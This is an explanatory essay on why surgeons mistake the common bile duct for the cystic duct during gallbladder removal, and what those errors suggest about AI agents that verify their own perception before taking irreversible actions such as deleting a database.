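# Lessons from surgical misidentification errors for AI systems that must verify their own perception

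## What is surgical misidentification, and why compare it with AI perception?

Surgical misidentification means mistaking one structure, place or patient for another during an operation and acting on that belief. The best-studied case occurs in laparoscopic cholecystectomy, in which surgeons use a camera to guide them as they remove the gallbladder through small cuts. The operation is routine. Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, put the yearly number of gallbladder removals at about 800,000 in the United States and 50,000 in the United Kingdom. In a small fraction of them, the surgeon cuts the main bile duct after mistaking it for a smaller nearby duct that has to be cut. An AI system that works on its own can make a similar error if it accepts a wrong reading of its surroundings and then takes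 a step that nobody can undo.

### The anatomy and the operation

The liver makes bile, a fluid that helps digest fat, and branching ducts carry it to the gut. The right and left hepatic ducts leave the liver and join to form the common hepatic duct. The gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile, connects to the common hepatic duct through the short cystic duct. Below that junction, the common hepatic duct becomes the common bile duct, which runs down behind the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and empties into it. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. In about three quarters of people, it branches off the right hepatic artery, according to Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky (2025), in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*.

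To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery but leave the common bile duct, the hepatic ducts and the right hepatic artery intact. These structures lie close together under fat and fibrous tissue, and inflammation can stick them to one another. Their layout also varies from person to person.

Singh and Brunt (2018) describe the standard technique in *Critical view of safety*. The surgeon works through four small openings. One instrument pulls the top of the gallbladder towards the patient's right shoulder, and another pulls its neck outwards and down. This opens the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver. The surgeon clears the tissue from the triangle, identifies the cystic duct and artery, clips and cuts them, and then separates the gallbladder from the liver.

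### How a surgeon comes to cut the wrong duct

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, reconstructed the typical error from the records of 252 injured patients. It begins with adhesions, bands of tissue that hold the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hide the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct rises into view and seems to run straight into the gallbladder, as the cystic duct does. Singh and Brunt warn that pulling the neck upwards instead of outwards makes this worse, because it lines up the common bile duct with the gallbladder.

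The surgeon then strips the connective tissue from this duct. Once free, the duct moves with the gallbladder and looks even more like the cystic duct, so the surgeon clips it and deliberately cuts it. While separating the gallbladder from the liver, the surgeon meets the main bile duct again, higher up, mistakes it for an adhesion or an "accessory" duct, and cuts it there too. The gallbladder comes out with a length of the main bile duct attached. In 27% of the operations that followed this pattern, Way and colleagues also found an injury to the right hepatic artery, often because the surgeon had mistaken it for the cystic artery.

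The liver keeps making bile, which can no longer reach the gut. The bile leaks into the abdomen, where it can cause peritonitis and sepsis, or backs up behind a clip. Surgeons recognise only about a quarter of bile duct injuries during the operation, according to the World Society of Emergency Surgery's *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (de'Angelis, Catena and colleagues, 2021). Most patients therefore learn of the injury after they have fallen ill.

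Repairing a severed duct usually takes a second major operation, in which a surgeon joins what remains of the duct to a loop of intestine. Piriianu, Toma and colleagues (2025), in *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025*, pooled 28 studies of treatment and found complications in 22.7% of patients and death in 2.9%. *Outcomes of Complex Iatrogenic Biliary Tract Injuries* gives estimates of the death rate as high as 5.7%. In about 9% of reconstructions, the new join later narrowed, which can cause repeated infections and slowly damage the liver. Hugh (2008), in *The Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy-Related Bile Duct Injury*, describes a patient who died of cirrhosis thirty years after the original mistake.

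Hugh cites an estimate that about half of injured patients sue. *Gallbladder Surgery Went Wrong* (Biron Markovich, 2026), a July 2026 report on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a patient due to receive about a million shekels. The report attributed the wrong cut to an optical illusion, but the court still found negligence because the team had not followed the rules of caution. Hugh argues that calling such an injury negligence does little to prevent the next one, since the surgeon is sincerely convinced of having found the right duct. The court's finding and Hugh's argument are compatible, because a surgeon may be unable to avoid misidentifying the duct but still able to follow a precaution that would expose the mistake.

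### How often it happens

In recent large studies, major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15 to 0.36% of laparoscopic operations, and broader counts of injuries range from 0.4 to 1.5% (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*). De'Angelis and colleagues report major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and injuries of any kind in 0.4% and 0.8%. At 800,000 operations a year in the United States, a rate of 0.1 to 0.3% would mean 800 to 2,400 major injuries annually.

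Clinicians usually class a bile duct injury as minor if it is a burn or partial cut with no loss of tissue, which a surgeon can usually stitch. A major injury involves lost tissue, typically because the surgeon has cut through the duct, and requires reconstruction. Hospital databases rarely record this detail, so researchers count something easier to find. In *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England* (2016), El-Dhuwaib, Slavin and colleagues used reconstruction within a year as a stand-in for major injury. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2025), Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues applied a similar rule to patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. A Texas study, covered in STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026), counted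 only injuries that doctors recognised during the first hospital stay.

| Patients | What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, laparoscopic inpatients | Injuries recognised during the first stay | 0.08% | STITCHES |
| England, 2001–2013 | Reconstruction within a year | 0.09% | El-Dhuwaib and colleagues; rate from Burns and colleagues |
| California, 2005–2014 | Major injuries only | 0.22% | de’Angelis and colleagues |
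| US Medicare, laparoscopic, 2010–2021 | Reconstruction within a year | 0.23% | Mullens and colleagues |
| California, 2005–2014 | Major injuries and bile leaks | 0.72% | de’Angelis and colleagues |
| Sweden, laparoscopic | All injuries, including leaks | 1.3% | de’Angelis and colleagues |

The two California figures come from the same operations, but including bile leaks more than triples the rate. A count that stops when the patient goes home also misses injuries discovered later. Doctors found a blocked hepatic duct in one of Hugh's patients fifteen years after the operation. Definitions do not explain all the variation, since the English and Medicare studies counted nearly the same event and found rates of 0.09% and 0.23%. The Medicare patients were all over 65 and in hospital, while the English study excluded patients with a stone in the bile duct.

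These differences can even make it unclear which technique is safer. Mullens and colleagues found injuries in 0.72% of robotic-assisted operations, in which the surgeon steers the instruments from a console, about three times their laparoscopic rate. The Texas researchers found the reverse, with injuries in 0.027% of robotic operations and 0.079% of laparoscopic ones. The Texas result is based on only 20 injuries and isn't adjusted for differences between patients, so it is weak evidence against the much larger Medicare study. *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026), a literature summary from the American College of Surgeons, reports that earlier comparisons of the two techniques rarely graded injuries on a standard scale.

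### Not seeing, seeing wrongly and cutting clumsily

All of these rates include duct injuries from any cause, and misidentification is only one. A surgeon may not see a duct hidden under inflamed tissue, and burn or clip it while working at what seems a safe distance. A surgeon may also see a duct clearly but mistake it for another, which is misidentification. Or a surgeon may know which duct it is and nick it with a clumsy movement.

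Way and colleagues blamed skill only when there was evidence of clumsy dissection, in which the surgeon accidentally cut or burned a duct already identified. They classed both hidden and mistaken ducts as misperception, since in both cases the surgeon had a false picture of the anatomy. But the two call for different help. Better exposure can reveal a hidden duct, whereas a surgeon who has misidentified a visible duct may be just as sure of the mistake after seeing a sharper image of it.

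Most serious injuries seem to result from misidentification. Hugh traced 42 of 49 cases to misidentification and four to other mechanisms, such as burns or attempts to stop bleeding; the records of the remaining three lacked enough detail to determine the cause. Hugh had selected cases in which the surgeon completely severed or blocked a major duct, which probably raises the share, because a slip of the hand more often leaves a partial cut. Abdallah and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, report that misreading the anatomy was the primary cause of 71 to 97% of injuries.

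Wrong-site surgery is another form of misidentification, in which the team operates on the wrong side of the body, the wrong level of the spine or the wrong patient. The false belief can come from a schedule or a consent form, before anyone has looked at the patient's anatomy.

### The same problem in an AI agent

An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, in software or in the physical world. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete an old test database. The company's live customer database has almost the same layout, and an outdated settings file connects the agent to that one instead. The agent lists the tables, finds the names it expects, and deletes the customer database.

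The agent's world model was wrong. A world model is an agent's working picture of its surroundings, which may exist as written notes or only implicitly in a neural network's internal activity. Here, the agent took the database it was connected to for the test database, and the list of tables was consistent with this because both databases have the same tables.

A checkpoint might have prevented the loss. A checkpoint is a fixed point before an irreversible step where the agent must verify stated conditions. For example, the agent might have to verify that the server's identifier matches the one the engineer supplied and that no customer has added a record in the past month. If a condition fails or can't be tested, the agent can escalate, which means handing the decision to a person or another system instead of acting.

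The robot example is closer to surgery. A repair robot has to cut a dead cable that runs beside a live one, and the two cross behind a bracket. Its software follows the dead cable into the crossing and the live cable out of it, and labels them as one cable. The checkpoint could be a voltage test at the spot where the robot plans to cut. If the meter detects voltage or gives no clear reading, the robot leaves both cables alone and calls an electrician.

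The three kinds of surgical failure have counterparts here. The bracket may completely hide the live cable, so the robot's arm strikes it while reaching for something else. The camera may show the live cable clearly, but the software may mislabel it. Or the software may label the cable correctly, but the cutter may slip. A voltage test at the cutting point catches a wrong label but doesn't prevent a slip.

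### What the comparison claims

Both the surgeon and the agent act irreversibly on an interpretation they cannot inspect directly. The surgeon identifies a duct in the moment of seeing it, with no record of how the brain reached that identification. Hugh points out that this weakens the standard advice to identify the anatomy before cutting, because every surgeon in the series believed they had already done so.

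An agent can be in the same position. Suppose its instructions tell it to make sure that it is using the test database. If it answers from what it already believes, it will say yes, which adds no information. A useful check needs evidence that would be different if the belief were false. The server's identifier would be different, but the list of table names would be the same.

This similarity is a reason to look at what surgeons have tried, but it does not show that the same remedies will work for AI agents, and some probably won't. A second surgeon has different eyes and different training, whereas a second copy of the same AI model has the same network and may repeat the same mistake. Surgeons also know in advance which two structures they should find entering a gallbladder, while an agent working in an unfamiliar computer system may not know what it should find.

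Bile duct injury is so rare that De'Angelis and colleagues name sample size as the main obstacle to measuring changes in its rate. Developers can avoid this problem with AI agents by putting an agent through the same staged mistake thousands of times and counting how often a checkpoint catches it.

Even within surgery, a remedy that targets the right error still has to be shown to work. Cosma and colleagues reviewed AI systems that identify gallbladder anatomy on the operating video. Some had already been tested during live operations, but the reviewers found no study in which such a system had reduced bile duct injuries.

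## Why do experienced surgeons see the wrong duct and feel sure?

Much of the evidence comes from 252 bile duct injuries that Way and colleagues reconstructed. They concluded that a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97% of cases and that technical skill was at fault in only 3%, a conclusion later papers often repeat. There is strong evidence that surgeons sincerely mistake one duct for another, but the 97% figure depends on how the team chose to classify the errors.

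### How Way and colleagues sorted the errors

Other doctors had referred all 252 patients to the team because of a major injury. The team had the surgeon's notes on each original operation and on any repair, along with X-rays and pathology reports. They also had unedited videotapes of 22 of the original operations. Three quarters of the surgeons had finished without suspecting an injury, so their notes often recorded what they believed before anyone knew the outcome. The team could compare that belief with the tape or with what another surgeon found during the repair.

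The researchers divided each operation into perceiving, deciding and acting, and looked for the stage at which it had gone wrong. They classed an error as misperception whether the duct was hidden or mistaken for another. They attributed an error to poor skill only if the surgeon's handling was clumsy. They attributed it to poor judgement or lack of knowledge if the surgeon departed from the standard technique or attempted keyhole surgery where it was inappropriate.

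The team also grouped the injuries into four classes, according to what the surgeon had damaged and how.

| Class | Share of injuries | Damage | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7% | A cut into the common bile duct, with no duct lost | In 72%, the surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct but noticed before cutting right through. In 28%, a small cut in the cystic duct accidentally ran on into the common bile duct. |
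| II | 22% | Damage to the side of the common hepatic duct, which later narrowed or leaked | Mostly clips and burns in a poorly exposed area (68%) or during attempts to stop bleeding (23%) |
| III | 61% | The common bile duct cut through and a length of it removed | The surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct. |
| IV | 10% | Damage to the right hepatic duct or one of its branches | In 64%, the surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct. In 36%, the surgeon damaged it without seeing it. |

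Surgeons looked straight at one duct and mistook it for another in about 72% of the 252 operations, the sum of these shares. Most of the other injuries in the 97% that Way and colleagues attributed to illusion involved a duct that the surgeon never saw.

### How the wrong duct comes to look right

In the typical class III injury, adhesions hide the cystic duct behind the neck of the gallbladder, and traction lifts the common bile duct into view where the cystic duct should be. Way and colleagues attribute the surgeon's certainty to how people recognise objects. A surgeon remembers the normal anatomy as a pattern in which a tube leads into the base of the gallbladder. Fat, blood and connective tissue cover parts of the real anatomy, so the surgeon has to recognise the duct from fragments. The surgeon does this quickly and without conscious reasoning, by finding the closest match to the remembered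 pattern. That match is usually the cystic duct, but in these operations it was the common bile duct.

*Surgery is Thinking*, a 2026 paper on the neuroscience of operating, similarly describes the surgeon as continually forming expectations about the anatomy and testing them against the video image. Both accounts borrow from general research on vision. Way and colleagues inferred what each surgeon perceived from what the surgeon did and wrote, rather than measuring it.

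In the 13 tapes of class III injuries, the surgeons began dissecting too low, beneath the hepatocystic triangle instead of along its lower edge. They mistook the tissue joining the gallbladder's neck to the common bile duct for the normal covering of the neck and the cystic duct, so they never opened the natural gap between the gallbladder and the main duct.

On these tapes, Way and colleagues saw no severe inflammation or jammed stones that could have masked the anatomy. A different surgeon performed each of the 22 taped operations, and the team judged all the surgeons adequately skilled, with little blood loss and clean dissection. Similarly, six of the operation notes in Hugh's series described a thin-walled, mobile gallbladder without adhesions, which should have been an easy case.

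The surgeon also changes the scene while trying to interpret it. Hugh's thesis quotes an earlier paper on this: "What is done influences what is seen." On six of the tapes, the surgeon pulled the gallbladder's neck mainly upwards, which brought the common bile duct into line with it. Once freed, the common bile duct also moves with the gallbladder. Surgeons expect the cystic duct to move this way, so the movement feels like confirmation that they have found it.

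Some surgeons in Hugh's series reported abnormal anatomy that they had probably created themselves. Seven blamed the injury on abnormal bile ducts, but in four of those patients the repairing surgeon found no abnormality. Hugh suspects that inflammation had stuck the ducts to the gallbladder or that traction had pulled them out of shape. In two cases, the operating surgeon had pulled the common bile duct up into a peak and interpreted it as a "double cystic duct".

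In other patients the anatomy really is unusual. On the three tapes of class IV injuries, the right and left hepatic ducts joined lower than normal, and the surgeon confused the right one with the cystic duct. In *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, Babel, Sakpal and colleagues (2009) describe three more injuries on the right side. They estimate that 4.8 to 8.4% of people have the variant most often involved, a low-lying duct from the back part of the liver's right lobe. Burns and colleagues reviewed a Japanese study of 1,289 patients in which unusual duct anatomy multiplied the odds of injury by about 17. The study included only about eight injuries, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 84.

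### Why knowing about an illusion does not remove it

Way and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge missing on the side facing inwards. Most people see a bright white triangle on top of the discs, although nobody has drawn one and the background is equally white everywhere. The visual system treats the missing wedges as parts of the discs hidden by another object, and the viewer sees that object. People still see the triangle after they learn how the effect works.

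A surgeon who has read about bile duct injuries can still see the common bile duct as the cystic duct, just as a viewer who knows the triangle is an illusion still sees it. Way and colleagues use these drawings only to show that false perception of shape is outside conscious control. The surgeon has less warning than the viewer, knowing only that such an illusion occurs in a few operations in a thousand and having no sign that the present operation is one of them.

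But the viewer can still avoid acting on the illusion, for instance by covering the discs and looking at the paper between them. The triangle then vanishes, because its apparent edges depend on the discs. A surgeon may likewise be able to test an identification while still believing it. Way and colleagues expected little from extra training, because attempts to train people out of such errors in other high-risk occupations had produced weak and temporary effects. They had more hope for technology that locates the ducts, such as cholangiography, in which the surgeon injects dye into the ducts and takes an X-ray.

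### Past success and the sense of risk

In Hugh's series of 49 injuries, nearly all the surgeons (46) were fully qualified and in specialist practice, and none were trainees. Nine had done more than 200 laparoscopic gallbladder removals without injuring a bile duct. In *Laparoscopic bile duct injury* (2008), Dekker and Hugh also analysed 49 cases and named three main influences on the error: underestimation of the risk, ambiguous visual cues, and "seeing what you believe".

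Hugh attributes the first of these to people judging how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example. Most surgeons have few or no duct injuries to recall. Hugh cites a calculation that, even at a fairly high injury rate of 0.4%, a general surgeon would cause one at most every five years. A long run of good results can then make the injury seem like something that happens to other surgeons.

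A run of 200 operations without an injury is weak evidence of a surgeon's safety. If every operation carries a 0.3% risk, about 55% of surgeons will have such a run by chance alone. At a risk of 0.1%, about 82% will. Even a surgeon with a risk of 1.5%, far above the usual rate for major injuries, has about a one in twenty chance of completing 200 operations without one. During such a run, the surgeon gets almost no feedback that the risk is still there.

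A false sense of safety may have contributed to these injuries, but this is much less certain. Hugh knew little about most of the surgeons' previous experience and had to infer their state of mind from the injury and what followed. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that overconfidence was the bias researchers most often identified in cases with complications. This evidence is also weak, because anyone who knows that an operation went badly can easily describe the surgeon as overconfident.

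The series also cannot show that experience is useless. Qualified surgeons perform a large share of gallbladder operations, so they would account for many of the injuries even if operations by beginners were more dangerous. To compare the two groups, Hugh would have needed the number of operations each had done without injury.

### How much experience helps

Studies that count uninjured patients find that experience helps, most clearly at the start. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, followed 55 surgeons through 8,839 operations as the technique was spreading. About 90% of the 15 bile duct injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. They estimated from a model that the risk fell from 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation to 0.17% in the fiftieth. Fifteen injuries are too few to determine the shape of the curve, but a tenfold fall is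 large. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a survey of 77,604 operations in the United States, also found significantly fewer duct injuries at institutions that had done more than 100 of these operations.

Surgeons now learn the operation under supervision, and further experience seems to help less. *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy* (Blohm, Sandblom and colleagues, 2022) analysed 154,934 operations in the Swedish national registry. In planned surgery, surgeons who did nine or fewer gallbladder removals a year had 41% higher odds of injuring a bile duct than those who did more than 33, and surgeons who did 10 to 19 had 58% higher odds. In acute surgery, there was no significant difference between the groups. In England, El-Dhuwaib and colleagues found that consultants who did more than 80 removals a year had about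 44% lower odds of causing an injury that needed reconstruction than those who did fewer than 20.

The evidence on surgeons' lifetime experience, as distinct from their yearly volume, is poor. Burns and colleagues could combine only three studies that compared surgeons who had done fewer than 100 operations with those who had done more. The less experienced surgeons had about 2.5 times the odds of an injury, but the margin of error ran from 0.27 to 22.7, so their true odds could be much lower or much higher than those of the experienced surgeons. Burns and colleagues also cite a US registry analysis in which teaching operations had 44% fewer injuries than others. This may be because supervisors give trainees the easier patients, or because having a second person watch the screen helps.

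Surgeons who change their equipment seem to lose part of the benefit of their experience. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, estimated from US Medicare records that surgeons would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to reach the injury rate of ordinary laparoscopy. In the study, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten robotic operations. Many of them presumably already knew gallbladder anatomy well, but that was evidently not enough to match the laparoscopic injury rate. The study can't separate learning to interpret a new view from learning to handle new instruments.

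Experience may also change what surgeons notice. In *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2023), Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues asked surgeons at different career stages to mark errors in nine operation videos. After excluding two outliers, they analysed 550 errors marked by eight surgeons. Consultants found no more errors than junior trainees, but they described them differently. When a surgeon in a video separated the gallbladder from the liver carelessly, consultants and senior trainees sometimes identified the problem as cutting in the wrong layer of tissue, but junior trainees never did. Eight surgeons are too few to support a general claim, and the task did not test whether anyone could spot a misidentified duct.

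These findings fit with Hugh's series. Practice gives surgeons a reliable pattern for recognising the cystic duct, which makes them faster and usually more accurate. The same pattern misleads them in the uncommon patient whose common bile duct fits it, and most surgeons see too few such patients to learn the exception.

### The dispute over touch

In open surgery, a surgeon can feel the gallbladder and ducts. Way and colleagues believe that losing this ability is the most important reason laparoscopic surgeons misidentify ducts. They compare feeling the anatomy to identifying coins in a pocket by their size, edges and texture. A hand can trace the surface of a gallbladder under tissue that hides it from a camera. The group's main evidence is that class III injuries were relatively rare before laparoscopy.

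*The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a 2026 review, takes a similar view. It puts the rate of bile duct injury at under 0.2% in open surgery and at 0.5 to 1.5% in the early years of laparoscopy. It also lists several changes that came with the new technique. Surgeons lost the sense of touch and depth vision, and they began to see the ducts from below instead of from above. Most had learned the technique on an unsupervised course lasting one to three days. Any of these changes could have caused the early rise in injuries.

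Hugh rejects the emphasis on touch, arguing that there is no firm evidence that surgeons need it to identify ducts and that injuries are similar in frequency and type in open and laparoscopic surgery. One of Hugh's own patients had an open operation, with no significant adhesions, and the experienced surgeon still removed a section of the right hepatic duct. This single case shows only that touch does not always prevent the error. Gordon-Weeks, Samarendra and colleagues give Hugh stronger support in *Surgeons Opinions of Legal Practice in Bile Duct Injury Following Cholecystectomy*, where they write that laparoscopy was riskier than open surgery in the 1990s but no longer is. Laparoscopic surgeons still cannot feel the ducts with their fingers, so if the extra risk has gone, they must have found other ways to compensate for the lack of touch. In 2009, however, Babel and colleagues still described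 laparoscopy as having the higher complication rate.

Robotic surgery offers only a partial test of how much depth vision and touch matter, since most robots restore the first but not the second. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) found about three times as many duct injuries per operation with the robot as with ordinary laparoscopy, and Mullens and colleagues found much the same. But few of the surgeons had much practice with the robot, so inexperience could explain the gap. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, reports that later studies of experienced robotic surgeons found major injuries in only 0.0 to 0.1% of operations. Depth vision clearly doesn't eliminate the error, but injury rates can be low even without touch. How much touch would help a surgeon in the rare deceptive case remains unknown.

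### How far to trust the 97%

Way and colleagues' criteria favour misperception as an explanation, because they count an error as misperception whenever a surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct believing it to be the cystic duct, however little the surgeon had done to check. But a surgeon who cuts after a brief look has also decided that a brief look is enough. Way and colleagues describe the dissections on the tapes as clean but, in retrospect, incomplete. In two of the three patients that Babel and colleagues describe, the surgeon misread the anatomy and clipped or injected dye without first clearing the tissue all the way round the gallbladder's neck. Clearing it might have revealed the mistake.

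Some of the other injuries fit the label poorly. In about 13 class II cases, the surgeon damaged the duct with clips and burns while trying to stop bleeding. Six more injuries occurred after surgeons placed a drainage tube in a duct of normal width. In about five class I cases, a small cut accidentally extended into the main duct. These add up to roughly two dozen operations, but 3% of 252 is only about eight, so Way and colleagues must have attributed most of them to illusion. Another reviewer might have blamed judgement or skill.

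Surgeons disagree about the cause of bile duct injuries. Gordon-Weeks and colleagues surveyed 117 British surgeons, and 44% named poor decision making or misinterpretation as the most important cause, a category that combines two causes Way and colleagues had separated. Only 34% of surgeons who had injured a bile duct themselves put the main blame on the surgeon or the hospital system, compared with 74% of those who had not. Surgeons who have caused an injury may have learned how convincing the illusion is, or they may have a reason to prefer a blameless explanation. The choice of label also has legal consequences, and Way and colleagues argue that the usual misperception does not amount to negligence. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2021 review of legal claims, accepts that misperception often causes the injury but lists improper surgical performance as the most common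 ground for a claim.

The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Patients whose surgeons noticed a small injury and repaired it on the spot had less reason to be referred to a specialist team, so the referred cases probably overrepresent unnoticed misidentifications. Hugh's series has the same weakness. In most of the class I injuries, the surgeon realised the mistake partway through the cut. But neither series included operations in which the surgeon mistook the duct and realised it before doing any damage. Without data on those operations, nobody can say how often the illusion arises or what fraction of surgeons recognise it before causing harm.

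Way and colleagues also knew how every operation had ended before they judged it, so they already knew which duct they were looking at when they picked out clues the surgeon had missed. A fairer test would mix tapes of injuries with tapes of uneventful operations, stop each one just before the cut, and ask surgeons who didn't know the outcome to name the duct. If most of them also misidentified the duct on the injury tapes, that would be strong evidence of a compelling illusion. If most identified it correctly, the original surgeon's haste or technique would look more important.

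The surgeons' own notes are stronger evidence. In 22% of cases, the surgeon recorded nothing unusual, and many described an operation as routine when they had cut through the main bile duct. We can therefore safely conclude that most major injuries begin with a sincere misidentification, but judgement and technique may still matter. A deliberate cut also doesn't show how sure the surgeon was, since a surgeon who noticed something odd and dismissed it would have made the same cut as one who never had a doubt.

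## Why do contradicting signs fail to correct the mistake?

In 188 of the 252 operations that Way and colleagues analysed, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised the other 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the harm. Many of these surgeons had evidence of the mistake, but some didn't notice it and others found a harmless explanation for it. In 34 operations, an X-ray showed the error but the surgeon failed to recognise it.

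### Signs the surgeons missed or explained away

In a class III injury, the surgeon cuts through the common bile duct and removes part of it. The 13 tapes of these injuries contain several clues that this was the wrong duct. The tapes can't show what the surgeons were thinking, so the last column also uses notes from the wider series.

| Sign | What it meant | How surgeons responded |
|---|---|---|
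| Extra lymph vessels around the duct | This was the common bile duct. | Some noted extra vessels as a variation in the patient's anatomy. |
| Clips too short to reach across the duct | The duct was too wide for a normal cystic duct. | They cut it anyway. Seven notes in the wider series mention a wide cystic duct. |
| The duct ran down behind the duodenum (all 13 tapes) | Only the common bile duct takes this course. | They cut it anyway. |
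| A large artery came into view after the cut (7 tapes) | The surgeon was working on the wrong side of the main duct. | They clipped it, usually mistaking it for the cystic artery. |
| A second duct was attached to the gallbladder (8 tapes) | This was the upper part of the main duct. | Four surgeons realised what had happened and four did not notice the duct. Others in the wider series called it an "accessory" duct. |

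Way and colleagues describe these clues as subtle and picked them out in hindsight. They found no difference between the tapes that would explain why four surgeons noticed the second duct and four did not. People can miss even large objects they aren't looking for. *Visual Illusions in Radiology*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules missed a large picture of a gorilla. Most failed to notice it even after looking straight at it, which the review calls inattentional blindness.

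Surgeons who do notice a sign may interpret it in different ways. In one of Hugh's cases, an experienced surgeon had already cut the common bile duct when she opened another structure and bile leaked out. She realised her mistake, stopped and called a specialist unit. Other surgeons in the series blamed similar leaks on an accessory duct, a small extra duct that some people have.

Surgeons who explain an unexpected duct as an accessory duct are often being reasonable. *Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* (Christou, Roux-David et al., 2021) cites a review in which accessory ducts occurred in 1 to 30% of patients, whereas surgeons cut the main duct in only a few operations in a thousand. Suppose that in 1,000 operations, surgeons meet an accessory duct in ten and the stump of a severed main duct in two. A surgeon who calls every unexpected duct accessory will be right five times out of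 six.

Now suppose the surgeon has also taken an X-ray on which the dye flowed only downwards. Say this happens in one in ten operations when the dye enters the correct duct, and always when it enters the main duct. Only one of the ten patients with an accessory duct would then have both signs, as would the two patients with a severed duct. The chance of a severed duct rises from one in six to two in three. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signs have unrelated harmless causes. A surgeon who explains away the X-ray and forgets it will judge the second duct as if it were the first odd finding.

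In the wider series, 88 surgeons noted an extra duct or a bile leak, and 55 of them recognised the injury. Another 36 noted only other oddities, such as unusual vessels, and none of them recognised it. Switching to open surgery because of a poor view did not help much, since surgeons found only six of the 33 injuries in those operations.

Even the pathologists who examined the removed gallbladders never independently discovered an attached piece of common bile duct. They had not chosen which duct to cut, so they had no decision to defend. They may not have been looking for a piece of the common bile duct.

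### Two kinds of X-ray

To take a cholangiogram, the surgeon makes a small cut in what seems to be the cystic duct, inserts a thin tube and injects dye. If it is the cystic duct, the dye enters the main duct and spreads both down towards the gut and up into the liver. The surgeon has normally clipped the duct above the tube, so if the tube is in the common bile duct by mistake, the clip keeps dye from reaching the liver, and the ducts there stay blank on the X-ray. The main duct may also look narrow where the tube enters.

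Surgeons in Way and colleagues' series took 60 routine cholangiograms, and 43 showed the injury. Surgeons read nine of these 43 correctly (21%), although two had cut through the duct before the film was developed. In 28 cases, the surgeon overlooked blank upper ducts or a narrowed main duct. In the other six, the tube was in the right hepatic duct and the surgeon thought the X-ray was normal. *Error traps and vasculo-biliary injury in laparoscopic and open cholecystectomy* (2008) lists failing to notice an unusual right hepatic duct on the X-ray as a known trap.

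Surgeons took another 18 cholangiograms because they already suspected an injury, and 17 of these (94%) revealed it. This suggests surgeons interpret the same kind of image differently depending on what they expect. A surgeon who suspects an injury looks for missing ducts, while one who believes the tube is in the cystic duct may treat the blank area as poor filling or look mainly for stones.

Some surgeons see the abnormality and still reject what it implies. Christou and colleagues studied 22 patients treated at a French hospital, nine of whom had had a cholangiogram during the original operation. On five of these X-rays, the surgeon noticed that the ducts in the liver were incomplete, but only two surgeons diagnosed the injury. The other operation notes included explanations such as a leak from the cystic duct, and one surgeon was "sure of his technique" and did not investigate. Better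 training in spotting missing ducts would not have been enough for the surgeons who missed the diagnosis, because they had already noticed that ducts were missing.

### How much of the gap comes from expectation?

The difference between 21% and 94% probably exaggerates the effect of expectation. Surgeons who suspected an injury usually had a reason, such as leaking bile or an unexpected duct, and this evidence would have helped them interpret the X-ray. Some had also cut more of the duct by then, which may have made the damage easier to see.

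Because other doctors had referred these patients, the series probably also leaves out many small injuries that surgeons caught on a routine X-ray and repaired on the spot. The 21% therefore doesn't measure how often a routine X-ray exposes a misidentification across all operations.

Every patient in the series had an injury, so there is no way to count false alarms. A surgeon who called every X-ray abnormal would have found all the injuries but would also have interrupted many safe operations. To measure the effect of expectation, researchers would need to show the same images, including normal ones, to people with different expectations.

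*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how well radiologists detect breast cancer when it is rare and when it is common. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, where about 1% of the images radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but 12% in the session. False alarms rose from 20% in normal work to 27% in the session, though the difference could be due to chance.

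The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so more than the rarity of cancer changed. But the images were the same, so the missed cancers can't have been harder to see. The detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, a much smaller change than in the cholangiogram comparison. Expectation probably matters in surgery too, but the mammogram study gives no reason to think it accounts for the whole gap.

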